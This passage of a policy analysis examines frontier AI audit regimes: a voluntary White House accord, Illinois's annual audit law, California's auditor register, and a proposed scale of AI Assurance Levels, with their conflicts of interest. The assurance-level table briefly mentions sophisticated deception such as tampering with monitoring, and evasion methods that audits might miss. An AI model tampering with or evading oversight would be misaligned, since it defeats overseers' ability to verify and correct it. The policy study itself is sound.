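The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, even though the company has a testing agreement with CAISI.

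CNA (2026) reported that officials and the six companies met again on 3 December and set dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will implement its internal controls. The companies committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

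On this timetable, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit. If the auditor helped write them, it would be checking its own work. A board that meets on 31 January might also have only a month of the auditor's findings to consider.

The Accord leaves nobody outside the companies to check whether they keep their promises. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company's auditor reports to its board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to show the report to the government or the public. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry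 Leaders* (2026).

The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), sees the Accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order that set up the NSA's review. Both are voluntary, so the main change is that companies now choose their own examiners.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois went further and made audits compulsory with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. According to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), it is the first American law to require annual audits, while New York's requires only one, when a developer becomes large enough to qualify.

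The duty begins on 1 January 2028 and, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each company must publish and follow a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The company must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

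The auditor checks whether the company met these duties. If the company promises in its framework to run a hacking test before release, the auditor should find out whether it did. But the company writes the framework, so if it sets a very high danger threshold, an auditor can hardly fault it for releasing a model that falls just below. The 2025 study of 12 companies' frameworks also found their thresholds vague.

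An auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so an accounting firm that also sells consulting to a developer might or might not qualify as its auditor, depending on how the courts read the term.

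The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The Act doesn't mention access to the models. An auditor could argue that it can't do its job without that access, but the company could answer that a compliance audit needs only documents.

The report must cover whether the developer "substantially complied", any important lapses, the company's internal controls and the methods of the audit. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends the same version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask to see the report, the developer can still redact it to protect trade secrets or security. Lawmakers exempted any unredacted audit report that the state holds from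 freedom of information requests, so they seem to have expected officials to get one sometimes, but the section on audits gives officials no right to one.

A bad report doesn't stop a company from releasing a model. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Since $3 million is at most 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered and trivial for the largest, bad publicity is probably the stronger threat.

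A developer can also meet its Illinois duties by complying with a federal rule, if the state accepts that rule as equivalent. The rule must require independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois, so the Accord as it stands wouldn't qualify.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, replied in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the work. His reply addresses capacity but not the lack of standards. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but barely exist for frontier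 AI. The legislature delayed the start from 2027 to 2028, which leaves about a year to write some.

### California regulates the auditors

California started by regulating the auditors through AB 1405, which became law in September 2026. The state must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors can sell or conduct the kinds of audit the law covers. According to the legislative summary on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor can't negotiate for a job with a client during the audit, or take on a client if a financial, business or employment tie would be likely to impair its judgement. The auditor gives its report to the client. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the state can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

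These penalties apply to bad auditors, not to developers that do badly in an audit. A companion measure, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems and models. MLex (2026) calls the two measures a first step towards future auditing requirements. Illinois will require audits a year before California's register has to open. An auditor that joins the register could use its registration to win business in both states.

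### How much an audit can establish

An "audit" can mean three weeks of sending prompts to a model or several years inside a company. In a January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between company documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
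| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, with all safeguards removable; safety records; interviews with staff | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any decision; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
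| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; surprise inspections; hardware tests | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly relies on what the company tells it. At AAL-2, it also reruns a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. Catching deliberate fraud would require at least AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues thought might become possible in early 2027 if investment started quickly. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and say the leading companies should reach AAL-2 soon.

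Some of the co-authors work for organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could win business from compulsory audits. To their credit, they are candid about the limits of the cheaper levels. They describe their cost figures as very uncertain. If the figures are roughly right, AAL-2 audits of all six signatories of the Accord would cost at least $6 million. That is a small sum for companies of that size, but more than half of what Congress gives CAISI in a year.

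Neither the Accord nor the Illinois Act specifies an assurance level. An Illinois audit could resemble AAL-2 in how it examines records and internal controls, but fall short of AAL-1 in how it examines the models if the developer refuses access to them.

Developers also pledged in September 2026 to host outside evaluators. Evaluators working inside a company could watch it make decisions, which the higher levels require and a visiting auditor can't do. The dates CNA reported in December are for hiring auditors, not for these pledges.

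### Auditors who depend on their clients

Private auditors would relieve governments of a hiring problem, because these firms can pay what AI researchers earn. Several firms can also work at once, one for each developer, while a single institute has to choose which models to test.

An annual audit is still slow compared with how often AI companies release models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart, and an auditor who finished in August would have seen neither. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the system changes enough to undermine them. They also want new releases and serious incidents to trigger new reviews, but Illinois requires only the annual audit.

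The biggest worry is that the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Illinois forbids a bonus for a good result, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year, and auditors will know this. There are so few large developers that losing one client could badly hurt a specialist firm.

Defenders of this arrangement can point out that companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts. Brundage and colleagues propose adding disclosure of all financial ties, standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. These measures would help, but auditors would still have an incentive to please the companies that pay them. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues insist that someone other than the audited company pay.

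Illinois could remove much of the conflict of interest by choosing and paying the auditors itself. It already charges large developers for the cost of running the Act, and it could charge them for the audits too. Developers would bear the same cost but could no longer dismiss an auditor they disliked. The federally funded research centres proposed for the NSA's reviews would also avoid the conflict.

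Confidential reports make the conflict harder to detect. Illinois makes developers describe and justify their redactions, which is a check on the public version. But it lets them remove the same passages from the state's copy, and officials can't tell whether an auditor was lenient if the relevant pages are missing. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving regulators the full report in some cases while the public gets a summary. That would suit Illinois, where officials must already protect the sensitive risk summaries that developers send them.

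### What the state must still do itself

Somebody has to judge whether an auditor did good work. California can remove an auditor from its register after a complaint, but the client, who receives the report, is unlikely to complain that the auditor was too lenient. Complaints are more likely to come from the auditor's own employees, and AB 1405 protects those who speak up. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. This non-profit body would have standards approved by the government and could withdraw accreditation. In the draft Great American AI Act, CAISI would do something similar by licensing private auditors.

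Such a body would need people who can tell a thorough hacking test from a superficial one by reading the logs and noticing that the auditor used a small token budget or gave up after two prompts. Public institutes struggle to recruit people with these skills, though such a body would need fewer of them.

The state should also be able to repeat some of the tests. Suppose auditors examine six developers each year and the state repeats the main tests from two of the audits, chosen at random. A careless auditor with two of the six clients escapes a check in a given year with probability

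4/6 × 3/5 = 0.4.

The state therefore has a 60% chance of checking the auditor's work in one year and an 84% chance over two. Even a small team could do that many checks, but it would need the model, the settings and, as with Scale AI's chemistry test, its own copy of any secret questions. The Illinois Act does not give the state any of these.

Comparing audits of different developers may be the hardest task to leave to outside auditors. Two companies could have the same ten faults in their safety practices. If one gives its auditor three weeks, the auditor might find two. If the other gives a different auditor six months, that auditor might find eight, and the more open company would look four times as bad. Audit reports in Illinois must describe the method, so a careful reader could spot the difference, but couldn't work out what the first auditor would have found with more time. A government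 can prevent this by setting a minimum level of assurance and requiring every auditor to run the same small test.

California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of the auditor scheme would cost $5–10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The upper figure equals CAISI's entire annual appropriation. That version of the bill provided for enrolling auditors and handling complaints about them, but not for repeating their tests.
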